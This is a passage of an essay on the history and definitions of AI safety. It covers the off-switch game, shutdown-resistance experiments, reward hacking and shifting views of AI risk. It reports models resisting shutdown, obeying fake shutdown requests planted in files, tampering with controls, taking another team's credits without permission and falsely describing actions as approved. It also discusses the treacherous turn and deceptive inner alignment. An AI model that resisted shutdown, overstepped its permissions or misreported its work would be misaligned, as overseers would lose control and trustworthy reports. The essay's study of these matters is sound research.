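When Biyani and colleagues ran tests without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the harder set rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 per cent. They then hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always obeyed genuine requests, obeyed 26 of 32 fakes, while Qwen obeyed none. Obeying a shutdown request from anybody is therefore also a fault, as it would be in the car with the toddler.

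The low rates in the main tests are encouraging, but they measure only whether models obey once asked to stop. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score perfectly. Their tests also gave models ordinary programming tasks, so they can't show what a model with harmful goals of its own would do.

### Whether the experiments use the theorems

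Several papers treat the formal and experimental work as one line of research. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes the off-switch game and then says that researchers have "since" studied related behaviour in language models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further by putting a language model in the place of the game's robot. But an experiment about an off switch does not necessarily test the off-switch game.

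To test the 2016 theorem, researchers would have to vary how unsure a model is about what the user wants and how often the user makes mistakes, then check whether the model defers more when it is less sure and less when the user makes more mistakes. Neither Schlatter and colleagues nor Biyani and colleagues did this. Both groups could have designed the same tests if nobody had proved the inequality, and Biyani and colleagues cite the game only as background.

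Their results hint that the theory might apply. In the main tests, models disobeyed least often when the message was that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. Further work is then worthless, so a robot built to help should stop. But a model that just follows its latest instructions would stop too. In the tests without a signature check, models were most obedient to a plain order from a human overseer, so the pattern may have little to do with the value of the work.

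Language models also fit the game's assumptions poorly. The robot in the game can disable its own switch, but *The Law of Stop* notes that a language model only produces text, so its resistance has no effect unless the surrounding program acts on that text. The paper also describes an instruction as just one more consideration for the model to weigh. Nobody has shown that this weighing resembles calculating expected value for the user.

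Omohundro's older and less mathematical idea has had more influence on experiments. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as tampering with shutdown controls or taking another team's resources. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these.

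In versions of the tasks that permitted the shortcut, the models took it 7.6 percentage points more often when it was useful than when it was useless. They took forbidden shortcuts 15.7 points more often when the approved procedure could not work, while telling them that the task was critical made no difference. Usefulness thus had its own effect, as Omohundro's argument would suggest. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues still say that their results don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, because it concerns many different final goals and they recorded only behaviour.

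The theorems have influenced methods for training agents more directly. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. He proposed training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, while still doing as well as possible in whatever time they get. In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents this way in simple grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button to get more time. Thornley also co-wrote *ShutdownMod*, so at least one person has worked on both the theorems and the tests.

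Thorstad thinks this training has a serious drawback. An agent trained this way chooses at random between a short and a long game, even if the coin in the long game is worth far more, whereas an ordinary agent would extend the game to reach the valuable coin. He also objects that the agent in Thornley's theorem has not received a request to stop. Such a request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people should take it into account. Thorstad credits this point to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose result he was still using ten years later.

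### From literal wishes to reward hacking

Another strand began with Wiener's warning about machines that grant wishes literally. Bostrom gave the warning a well-known form in 2003 with his paperclip machine, and later called the general fault "perverse instantiation". Burden and colleagues explain why a limit on the goal might not help. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it might turn the planet into equipment for recounting them.

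Machine learning researchers usually use the term "reward hacking" for a more modest version of the problem, in which a system scores well without doing the task its designers intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put it on the field's research agenda in 2016. The following year, Jan Leike and colleagues built small grid worlds in which standard learning algorithms could game their rewards, and many did badly.

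*Instrumental Choices* gives recent examples of similar behaviour. One task required a model to cover a budget shortfall so that a cloud service would not slow down. When the approved methods left it 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without the required permission. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. In other runs, Gemini Flash described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department, and two models presented an analysis as properly submitted when the official submission had failed.

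Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined 83 clear cases in which a model took a shortcut to complete a task. In 69 of them, the model had opened the relevant policy, or another document that set out the limits, before it broke the rules. These models had not misunderstood what people wanted. The cases are a small example of the objection to Yudkowsky's early hopes for Friendly AI, that understanding a rule doesn't guarantee following it.

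The behaviour may not be reward hacking in the strict sense. Training might have rewarded these models for finishing tasks by any means, but the models might also have given the user's goal too much weight. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues mention reward hacking as a related explanation and say that their tests can't identify it. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, a simple reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

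### How the two strands score

| Test | Switching machines off | Literal wishes and reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Passes from 2008 onwards | Passes in part |
| Persistence | Passes, with some drift since 2025 | Passes only under a broad definition |
| Retention | Passes in theory, weak in experiments | Passes in part |

The evidence that ideas were passed on is unusually good for the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite both Omohundro's work and that of Soares and colleagues, explain what each had shown, and say exactly which assumption they changed. The 2017 analysis grew out of a workshop in a series supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky worked. The link to Turing is weaker, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote him at the start of their paper but their mathematics doesn't depend on his work.

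The idea of reward hacking was passed down less consistently, and it has several possible sources. Burden and colleagues leave Wiener out of their first era. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't cite him either, but they cite a management scholar's 1975 article on much the same mistake in organisations, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". People who set targets for employees had many opportunities to discover the problem without reading about machines.

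Soares, Hadfield-Menell, Thornley and Biyani would probably all accept that the shutdown problem is how to build a capable machine that doesn't prevent people from stopping it. This definition is narrow enough to exclude most other AI research, so the strand passes the test of persistence. But in the recent experiments, on the set of tasks where models disobeyed most, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious. This adds the different question of how to decide whether an order is genuine, which is a familiar problem in computer security and has little to do with a drive for self-preservation.

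The wish-granting machine and the model that moves another team's credits have less in common. Wiener's machines did exactly what people told them, while the models in *Instrumental Choices* broke explicit rules to complete a task. They are examples of one problem only if that problem is defined as any pursuit of a stated target at the expense of what people want. That definition would also cover the hospital program that predicted costs instead of illness.

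Researchers who study shutdown have clearly retained earlier results. They know why a fixed reward fails, and they distinguish a machine that allows its shutdown from one that tries to cause it. Research on reward hacking has produced a name, a stock of examples and some test environments, but no result comparable to the inequality in the off-switch game. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could use the term "reward hacking" without citing anyone.

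## The case that the central problem has been replaced several times

Research on switching machines off is a small part of AI safety, and its history may not be typical. The main danger described in the field's best-known texts changes every few years. The kind of machine the writers have in mind and the remedy they propose also change.

| Stage | Stated problem | System imagined | Proposed remedy | Dropped from earlier work |
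|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI, from 2001 | A self-improving AI may have goals that harm people | One program that rewrites its own code | Goals the AI can correct as it learns | The plan to build any superintelligence quickly |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | The first superintelligence may take over the world in pursuit of the wrong goal | One system far ahead of all rivals | Solve the control problem in advance | The expectation that one small institute would build it |
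| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | Learning systems cause accidents | Cleaning robots and similar machines | Experiments on five technical problems | Superintelligence as a premise |
| Human feedback and hidden goals, 2017 to 2021 | People can't write down what they want, and training may produce other goals | Neural networks | Learn from human judgements, look for deception | Goals written by a programmer |
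| Misuse, testing and governance, from 2022 | People may do harm with language models, and companies may release unsafe ones | Chatbots already in wide use | Tests before release, company policies, laws | The focus on the machine's own goals |
| Automated AI research, 2026 | AI may improve AI faster than people can check it | Many copies of a model working on its successor | A slower pace, outside evaluators, international cooperation | The assumption that people do the research |

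### The texts behind the table

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) addressed the people who would write the first superintelligent program, after the Singularity Institute had started to doubt its plan to build one as fast as possible. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was for a wider public, and its argument has roughly five steps:

1. An AI improves so quickly that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.
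2. It could have almost any final goal, because intelligence and goals can vary independently. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Because of instrumental convergence, it would seek survival and resources whatever its goal.
4. While the AI is weak, it behaves well so that its makers leave it alone. It turns on them once they can no longer stop it, in what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".
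5. Its makers therefore can't learn by trial and error, and have to solve the problem before they build it.

Bostrom considered both limiting what an AI can do and choosing what it wants. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, citing his book, explains two of his terms. "Indirect normativity" means telling the AI how to work out what people value instead of telling it what they value. "Incentive wrapping" means adding extra rewards to the AI's goal for the people who helped create it. Both ideas depend on one project being able to write a goal into one machine, and nobody makes language models that way.

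In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and his co-authors defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five research problems with a cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it covers a mess so that it no longer sees one.
- Scalable oversight: it has to learn which lost objects to keep without asking its owner about every one.
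- Safe exploration: it tries out ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that people can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which can make the discussion needlessly speculative. A reader who thinks superintelligence is impossible could still accept everything in the paper.

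Some insiders say this was partly the intention. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, says that people worried about extinction adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to make their field respectable by including problems like "making self-driving cars not crash". It gives *Concrete Problems* as the example. If this is right, the stated problem changed more in 2016 than the private worry did. But this is one participant's view of other people's motives, written years later.

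Researchers next replaced written goals with learned ones. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such answers, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. This made goals easier to specify and drew attention to whether a trained network would adopt them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might produce a network that pursues a different objective from the one it is trained on. Such a network might also behave well during training to avoid being changed. Their problem of "inner alignment" resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but they explain how the wrong goal could arise even when the training objective is right.

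GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave many more researchers a reason to care about the difference between what a system can do and what it tries to do. Researchers had previously dismissed this difference, but now their products depended on it. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by the same former research director, explains that GPT-3 only predicted the next word of a text and didn't follow instructions. To get a French translation of "apple", a user could list other fruits with their French names, then end the list with "apple" and a blank. The model could already translate the word, and further training taught it to do so on request.

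After ChatGPT's release, the emphasis moved to people who misuse models and companies that release them. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which defines safety broadly, dates from this period. The dates are approximate, since a large group of researchers had already published a report on malicious uses of AI in 2018. The main new development after 2022 was that governments set up institutes to test the models.

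In 2026 the emphasis moved again. In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though the company used its own models to make the ratings. Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation.

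### Overlapping topics

A table with one row for each period makes the stages look more separate than they were. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues tried to map the field without deciding its divisions in advance. They collected forum posts and papers and used a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects received similar numbers. An algorithm then sorted the texts into five groups, which the researchers labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

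The conclusion that several subfields were "emerging in parallel" fits the replacement account badly. Work on the foundations of rational agency, which belongs to the early stages, continued as the field branched out into language models and governance.

The method can't settle the question, because this kind of algorithm divides texts into however many groups the analyst requests, and texts with similar vocabulary may address different problems. The study also measures what people wrote about, while the replacement account is about which danger they thought most important. Researchers can keep working on a topic long after the field stops treating it as central.

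### Which parts of Bostrom's argument survived

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, an essay written at Bostrom's own institute, Adamczewski (2019) examined the reasons people gave for working on AI. He found that *Superintelligence* combined a focus on alignment, an assumption that AI would improve in a sudden jump, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. Later writers had given up one or more of these.

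| Argument | Focus on alignment | Sudden jump | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Paul Christiano and Katja Grace | Yes | No | Left open |
| Misuse, war and competition | No | Not needed | Rarely |

Most of the book's argument depends on the jump. Without it, a single system would probably not get far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate the world. People would also see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail, so a treacherous turn would be less of a surprise. They could correct mistakes as they went, which makes it harder to argue that alignment must be solved in advance.

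Christiano and Grace argued that gradual progress could still end badly if companies put misaligned AI to work throughout the economy, because human values would slowly lose their influence. A reply to Adamczewski points out that the danger Bostrom described depends on how far the leading AI is ahead of other AIs, while the one Christiano and Grace described depends on how far AIs in general are ahead of people.

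The obvious objection is that people could fix the fault while the systems were still weak. According to the same reply, the fault may be visible but hard to fix, and companies may keep using the system because it is "aligned enough" for the work it does. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with governments quarrelling over each one, some banning research and others speeding it up. These answers are plausible, but they depend much more than Bostrom's argument did on how companies and governments behave.

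The arguments in the last row of the table depart further from Bostrom. Adamczewski discusses the misuse of AI, a greater chance of war between major powers, and competition that wears away what people value. Any powerful technology might pose these risks, and in 2019 few people had explained why AI was special. He also found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one, and that it was often unclear which of them motivated a given person.

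Several readers thought his before-and-after picture was too neat. One noted that keeping an AI's values stable while it modifies itself was an early concern that has nothing to do with sudden growth, while fear of an arms race is a recent one that partly depends on it. Another suspected that many people had thought sudden growth unlikely but worth preparing for. If so, those people had never predicted it, and giving up the idea would matter less for them.

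A field's typical argument can change without anyone changing their mind if the field admits new people. Some people in 2010 surely thought that the main risk from AI was its use by bad people, but nobody counted them as part of this community. If the community later let them in, the field could have a new central problem, but it would be misleading to say that Yudkowsky or Bostrom had changed their views.

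### Garfinkel's doubts and the reply

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at Bostrom's institute, examined the old argument at length in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He isn't a fully independent source, because Adamczewski credits him with many of the ideas in the 2019 essay. He was also sympathetic to the field and wanted it to grow.

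Garfinkel expected AI to get better at one task after another, with each system a little more general than the last. By the time one system could do everything a person can, other systems would already do most things better than people, and the failures of those systems would have revealed any basic safety problem. He thought this would make people better prepared but would not solve everything, pointing out that people have seen climate change coming for decades and still haven't dealt with it properly.

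He also thought that the classic arguments relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on simple thought experiments. Several of the thought experiments assume that a machine will get human preferences wrong because they are too subtle for anyone to state precisely. But machines have learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, even though nobody can state precisely how to do either.

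Garfinkel's objection to counting possible goals also applies to human preferences. Most of the ways a person could want the matter in a room arranged would involve tearing everything in it apart, because far more arrangements are scattered than intact. People don't want this, because evolution and upbringing didn't pick their preferences at random. He therefore thinks it matters less what most possible designs are like than whether the process that produces AI tends towards harmless ones.

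The newer arguments seemed more plausible to him but rested largely on a few recent blog posts. Lempel and colleagues report that he would not have felt comfortable telling people to change careers, or donors to give millions, on that basis alone. This is a serious objection to the cumulative account because, in his view, the field in 2020 had one detailed argument with weak premises and several better ones that nobody had worked out.

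One reply to Garfinkel is that people took the old arguments too far, but the arguments were not false. A machine could in principle combine high intelligence with any goal, and many goals would give it a reason to seek power. The mistake was to make predictions about real systems directly from these abstract claims, without asking how developers would build them. On this view, later researchers supplied the missing steps, as scientists do in a young field.

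Garfinkel largely agreed about those two claims. He had never thought them incorrect, but he thought writers had treated them as nearly enough to show a high risk, when they were far from enough. He didn't extend this view to the claim that there would be a sudden jump. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected growth to speed up greatly, but they disagreed about how sudden and how local the change would be. If it turns out to be neither sudden nor local, the classic argument contained a false premise, and adding further steps would not repair it.

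He also suggested that the old and new arguments share the idea that people may be unable to stop systems they build if those systems are more powerful than people and have subtly different goals. Bostrom and Christiano could both accept this as a statement of their problem. It excludes misuse and most of *Concrete Problems*, whose robots are not more powerful than people. So the same problem appears at three or four of the six stages, but it has not always been the central one.

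### A dispute about what the past said

In 2023, members of the same community disagreed about what its early texts had claimed. GPT-4 had just come out, answered ethical questions sensibly, and usually did what people meant. Some observers concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong, because he had written stories about machines that misunderstand wishes. In one, a person asks a device to get their mother away from the centre of a burning building, and it throws her out.

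Matthew Barnett, a regular contributor to LessWrong, made a more careful version of this criticism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He said explicitly that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had never expected AI to be unable to understand human values. He claimed that the Institute had expected two separate things to be hard: producing a function that people could consult and that would rate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and making an AI care about that function. He thought GPT-4 had nearly solved the first, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether it is good. He concluded that the Institute should now consider alignment easier than it did before.

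Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting it to prefer the right thing. His stories about wishes were meant to show how complicated the right thing is, which makes it harder to instil precisely. In his view, better predictions of human judgement help with alignment about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. He conceded that he had not expected anything like GPT-4, and said this was why his older texts didn't guard against this misreading.

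Barnett replied, correctly, that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky rebutted. It helps to separate the three claims and check each against the early texts.

The Institute did not predict that machines would fail to understand people. It wrote in its technical agenda, which Barnett himself quotes, that it is not enough to build a system "smart enough to figure out the intended goals". It compared such a system to people, who can learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraception. In Soares's paper on learning values, the AI understands its designers but may still not act as they intended. Even *Creating Friendly AI* assumed that an AI could know what people would call unfriendly.

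Barnett has better evidence that the Institute thought specifying human values was hard in itself. The same agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this fairly realistic and attributed the flood first of all to what Mickey had left out of the objective. But the agenda also proposed that a machine might learn values from examples, much as it learns to recognise cats. The Institute clearly thought that writing values down was hopeless, but it is less clear how hard it expected learning them to be.

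Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Institute, read one of Barnett's main quotations differently. Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". According to Bensinger, Soares meant finding the part of an AI's own model that represents what people want, and connecting it to the AI's goals in a way that survives when the AI's understanding of the world changes. Asking GPT-4 a question does not do this. Bensinger acknowledged that "value specification", the Institute's own term, was confusingly vague.

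Nobody disputes that the Institute failed to foresee when machines would understand ordinary language. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Barnett suspects that the Institute expected machines to understand language only just before they became dangerous, too late for that understanding to be useful. Bensinger agreed that the early arrival of GPT-3 and GPT-4 was a reason to revise some of the Institute's predictions.

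How large the revision should be depends on what people can do with the new ability. Barnett's critics pointed out that a program can also telephone a person to ask whether an outcome is good, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. His defenders replied that a person on the telephone is slow and lacks context, whereas a model could be part of the AI and advise it at every step. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers another reason for some optimism. Present-day models understand concepts such as honesty early in their development, so these concepts may well shape the models' motivations. Evolution could not make early humans value genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it.

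A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but thought he had worded it carelessly. One reader remarked that someone who reads the old essays today may know their contents better than their author does from memory. Kuhn's account of Dalton supports this point. Yudkowsky may be correctly reporting what he believed in 2008, but the field inherited the text, and many readers took it to be about machines that misread instructions.

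### From Friendly AI to alignment

The field's names changed with its problems, though not at the same times. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, and Bostrom preferred "the control problem". By 2014 the Institute wanted a more serious name than "Friendly AI" but disliked "the control problem". There are at least three accounts of how it chose "alignment".

On the first account, Stuart Russell supplied the word "alignment". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on LessWrong, traces it to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay he published in November 2014. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, someone with access to the Institute's drafts recalls that Russell suggested the word to the Institute earlier that year, before anyone used it publicly. The drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but "aligned AI" by 20 November.

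In the second account, Yudkowsky and Soares say their paper on corrigibility introduced the term "AI alignment problem" in 2014. The two accounts can both be true if Russell contributed "value alignment" and Yudkowsky and Soares adapted it into "AI alignment". The Institute had a reason to drop "value", since it didn't want people to think that learning human values was the whole problem.

Russell's reported answer appears to contradict the first account. Someone who asked him at a public event later wrote that he denied coining the problem's name. He may have meant only that the idea is older. The phrase is certainly older, because Shapiro and Shachter published a paper on "value alignment" at an AAAI conference in 2002. It had 18 citations when the LessWrong discussion mentioned it, and no one has shown that Russell had read it. The paper is a clear example of a forerunner discovered afterwards.

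Christiano, who had called his subject "AI control", renamed his blog "AI Alignment" around 2017 at the Institute's suggestion. A newsletter and a web forum adopted the term in 2018, and Wikipedia editors did so in April 2020. Christian's *The Alignment Problem* appeared that October.

The meaning of "aligned" changed as the word spread. In its 2014 agenda, the Institute called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, but in its 2016 agenda it meant aligned with the interests of the operators. Christiano meant a system that tries to do what its operators want, whether or not it succeeds. A system that faithfully helps a dictator is aligned in Christiano's sense but not in the 2014 sense, because its goals are hardly beneficial.

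According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, researchers working with language models began to use "alignment" for getting a model to do what people want. The word had meant getting the model to *want* to do it, which leaves open how anyone could tell whether a model wants that. A company that calls its model aligned usually means that the model seems aligned, without having proof.

"Safety" and "alignment" have also swapped connotations. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* mentions a researcher who recently claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and who might have said the opposite five years earlier. In 2021 "alignment" was the more specific word for preventing extinction, but it has since come to refer to ordinary product work. Counting how often either word appears over time therefore mixes several problems into what looks like the history of one.

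### The return of the intelligence explosion

Sudden self-improvement was central to Friendly AI and to *Superintelligence*. *Concrete Problems* set it aside, Christiano and Grace made arguments that didn't depend on it, and around 2020 few people outside the Institute were working on it. Its return in 2026 counts against the view that the field has only moved from one new problem to the next.

Someone who argues that the central problem has been replaced can point to changes in both the problem and its remedy. Yudkowsky imagined a program that understands its own code and rewrites it. Companies now use many copies of a model to run experiments on a successor, mostly under human supervision and on expensive computer chips. The need for supervision and chips may keep progress gradual. The remedy of asking a handful of large companies to slow down is also new, since it wasn't available in 2001.

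The reasoning, however, is still Good's, and one of Yudkowsky's early questions, how to keep an AI's goals safe while the AI is changing, has returned with it. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* warns that a superintelligence designed by other AIs might work completely differently from present systems, so today's methods of aligning and checking AI systems would no longer apply. Some of the people are also the same. Amodei was on the 2011 call about the Institute's work, was the first author of *Concrete Problems*, and wrote the 2026 essay on pacing.

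So the concern has recurred, but that alone doesn't make the history cumulative. The Institute had worked on self-modifying AI in the meantime. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that builds a successor only if it can prove the successor is safe. They ran into Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent logical system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true, so such an agent can't fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Christiano argued in 2014 that self-improvement needed no special theory, because an AI that reasons well under uncertainty would treat its own redesign like any other decision.

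The test would be whether the people now automating AI research are building on this work. The 2013 result is about agents that prove theorems about code, and it is hard to apply to neural networks, whose workings nobody wrote down. Christiano's reply is easier to apply because it gives a reason for leaving the problem alone, and researchers can now check whether that reason holds for current systems. If they check, the earlier work counts as retained even though it was mostly set aside. If they meet the same difficulties without knowing that anyone had studied them, this is recurrence in the weaker sense, and part of the past twenty-five years was wasted.

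### Well supported or merely kept

The best answer to the replacement account is that changing the premises can be a good sign. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors in Vienna to wash their hands before delivering babies, because he believed that particles from corpses caused childbed fever. Later doctors blamed bacteria instead but were right to keep the advice, because deaths had fallen when people washed their hands, whatever the explanation. Perhaps each generation has likewise found a better explanation of a real danger from advanced AI.

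But people also keep conclusions out of habit, or because their careers depend on them, and look for new premises when the old ones fail. Semmelweis could use death rates to tell these two possibilities apart. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes, but there are other ways to tell.

The simplest test is whether people's confidence changed when they gave up a premise. Suppose someone in 2014 thought a sudden jump was as likely as not, and put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent with a jump and 10 per cent without one. Their overall estimate was 30 per cent. If they later rule out a jump, it should fall to 10 per cent. It can return to 30 per cent only if a new argument triples their estimate for gradual progress, and they should be able to say what that argument was and when they encountered it. If their estimate never moved, they probably didn't hold it for the reasons they gave.

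By this standard, Christiano and Grace do rather well. When they dropped the jump as a premise, they offered a separate account of how things might go wrong and left open whether the result would be an existential catastrophe, so their conclusion weakened along with their premises. It would be more suspicious if a writer replaced the jump with misuse or war and still claimed that extinction was just as likely, since Adamczewski found that those dangers are rarely on that scale.

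A new premise is also more convincing if people who don't share the conclusion accept it. Many engineers who don't fear superintelligence agree that systems exploit badly chosen rewards, because they have seen it happen. Far fewer outsiders accept that a trained network will hide its goals until it is powerful. The second claim may still be true, but anyone who relies on it should say in advance which experimental results would count against it. The dispute over GPT-4 was hard to settle partly because nobody had said beforehand what a machine with good common sense would prove.

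## What decides between the accounts: definitions and records of influence

Two historians could agree about every document in the history of AI safety and still date its start decades apart because they define the term differently. Even with a shared definition, they could disagree about whether later researchers learned anything from earlier ones. Letters and reference lists can show who learned from whom, but they can't settle which definition to use.

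### What researchers profess and what they apply

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who named the Catastrophic Conception, defend a broader one in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any size from AI systems.

They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but would judge particular cases by the narrower one. Philosophers call the concept people believe they are using "manifest", and the concept that guides their judgements "operative". Someone whose manifest concept of AI safety covers all harm may still treat work on biased algorithms or surveillance as a different field.

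Harding and Kirk-Giannini support this mainly with descriptions of the field by people inside it. In 2021, for example, researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined safety research as work that makes machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Such descriptions are indirect evidence of an operative concept, the one people use in practice, because they record what people say about the field. A list of grants that a safety funder had rejected as off-topic would be better evidence.

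One of their examples of the broad definition is also doubtful. They quote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but that paper covers accidents that result from poor design, which leaves out deliberate misuse, and its introduction lists fairness and privacy as separate concerns. Its definition includes more than catastrophes but not every kind of harm.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky come closer to the narrow usage in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They discuss the near future of AI in one section and whether AI "operates safely" in a separate section on machines that approach human intelligence.

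Harding and Kirk-Giannini also claim that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They cite a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but give no date for it, so it can't show what the phrase meant when people first used it. Weld and Etzioni were already writing about "agent safety" in 1994, in a paper whose examples of harm included deleted files and an abandoned steamroller.

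### How the starting date moves

| What marks the field | Earliest candidate | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm from AI | 1950: Wiener on automatic factories | 1994: Weld and Etzioni on a planner that avoids harm |
| Catastrophic harm from AI | 1951: Turing on machines taking control | 2001: *Creating Friendly AI* |
| A community that sees the problem as its own | 1972: Michie's conference | 2001: the Singularity Institute, once it had taken up the problem |
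| The name | 1995: an article with "Safe AI" in its title | 2010 to 2012: Yampolskiy's and Muehlhauser's use of "AI safety" |

The left-hand dates apply if a warning, a single meeting or a similar phrase counts as an origin. The right-hand dates apply if an origin must be technical or sustained work, a lasting group, or the name itself. Older candidates may exist, and Samuel Butler's warning of 1863 would come first in the top two rows if evolving machines count as AI.

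Requiring catastrophic harm rather than any harm moves the start date by only one year in the first column and seven in the second. Requiring more than a warning moves it by more than forty years. People who argue for Wiener over Yudkowsky, or the reverse, may therefore disagree more about whether a field can begin with an article that nobody followed up than about what AI safety covers.

The size of the harm matters much more for deciding who belongs to the field afterwards, because only the broad definition includes work like the study of the hospital program.

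Even the broad definition excludes some work that fairness researchers care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out research on who may legitimately hold power over others, and research on transparency for its own sake. A method that helps people challenge an automated decision doesn't necessarily count either, because it may get them justice without preventing the next bad decision. Anne Cleary's 1966 study of the SAT is also excluded, unless a weighted sum of exam answers counts as an AI system.

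### The case for each definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They want one that explains what accepted safety research has in common and helps reduce harm.

On the first point, they argue that much of the work accepted as AI safety has no special connection to catastrophe. Researchers who study how a neural network works, or how it responds to manipulated inputs, mostly experiment on present systems. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both, so a definition that included only research on the bomb-making instructions would divide a single problem.

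They also think the narrow definition makes it harder to reduce harm. If catastrophic risks automatically take priority, a project that would prevent a great deal of ordinary harm gets lower priority. Two teams could run the same experiment on a present model, and only the team that added an argument about future systems would count as doing AI safety. People who add that argument usually believe in the danger already. Companies could also talk about distant risks while resisting regulation of their current products.

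A defender of the narrow definition can reply that a broad field would neglect catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority, and would keep its priority if it deserved it. If it did not deserve priority, they add, then favouring it was making people less safe.

This answer assumes that somebody can compare the merits. A hospital can measure within a year whether a new model selects sicker patients, but nobody can measure how much a paper on shutdown reduced the chance of a takeover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work on existing systems is easier to assess. Funders who reward measurable results would then gradually shift towards work on present harms, even if the larger danger were real. A separate name, like a separate budget, can protect work whose results are hard to measure.

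Their comparison also favours their own side. They compare an imagined research community that ranks projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent with communities that rank projects in some other way. The first community prevents more harm almost by definition. Real funders estimate this badly, so a crude rule may do well compared with their actual judgement.

The narrow definition also captures what was unusual about Friendly AI, the fear that the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it. The case for the broad definition is stronger when a government is choosing which experts to consult, since governments have to deal with all the harms.

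Neither argument settles whom a historian should include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose a concept for its usefulness now, which is a sensible way to organise conferences and laboratories. Butterfield objected to choosing ancestors this way. A historian can instead ask which concept people were applying at the time. In 2012 Muehlhauser gave machine ethics one paragraph, and in 2016 *Concrete Problems* described fairness research as related work. Neither treated the field in question as part of the same enterprise as their own work.

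### Who writes papers with whom

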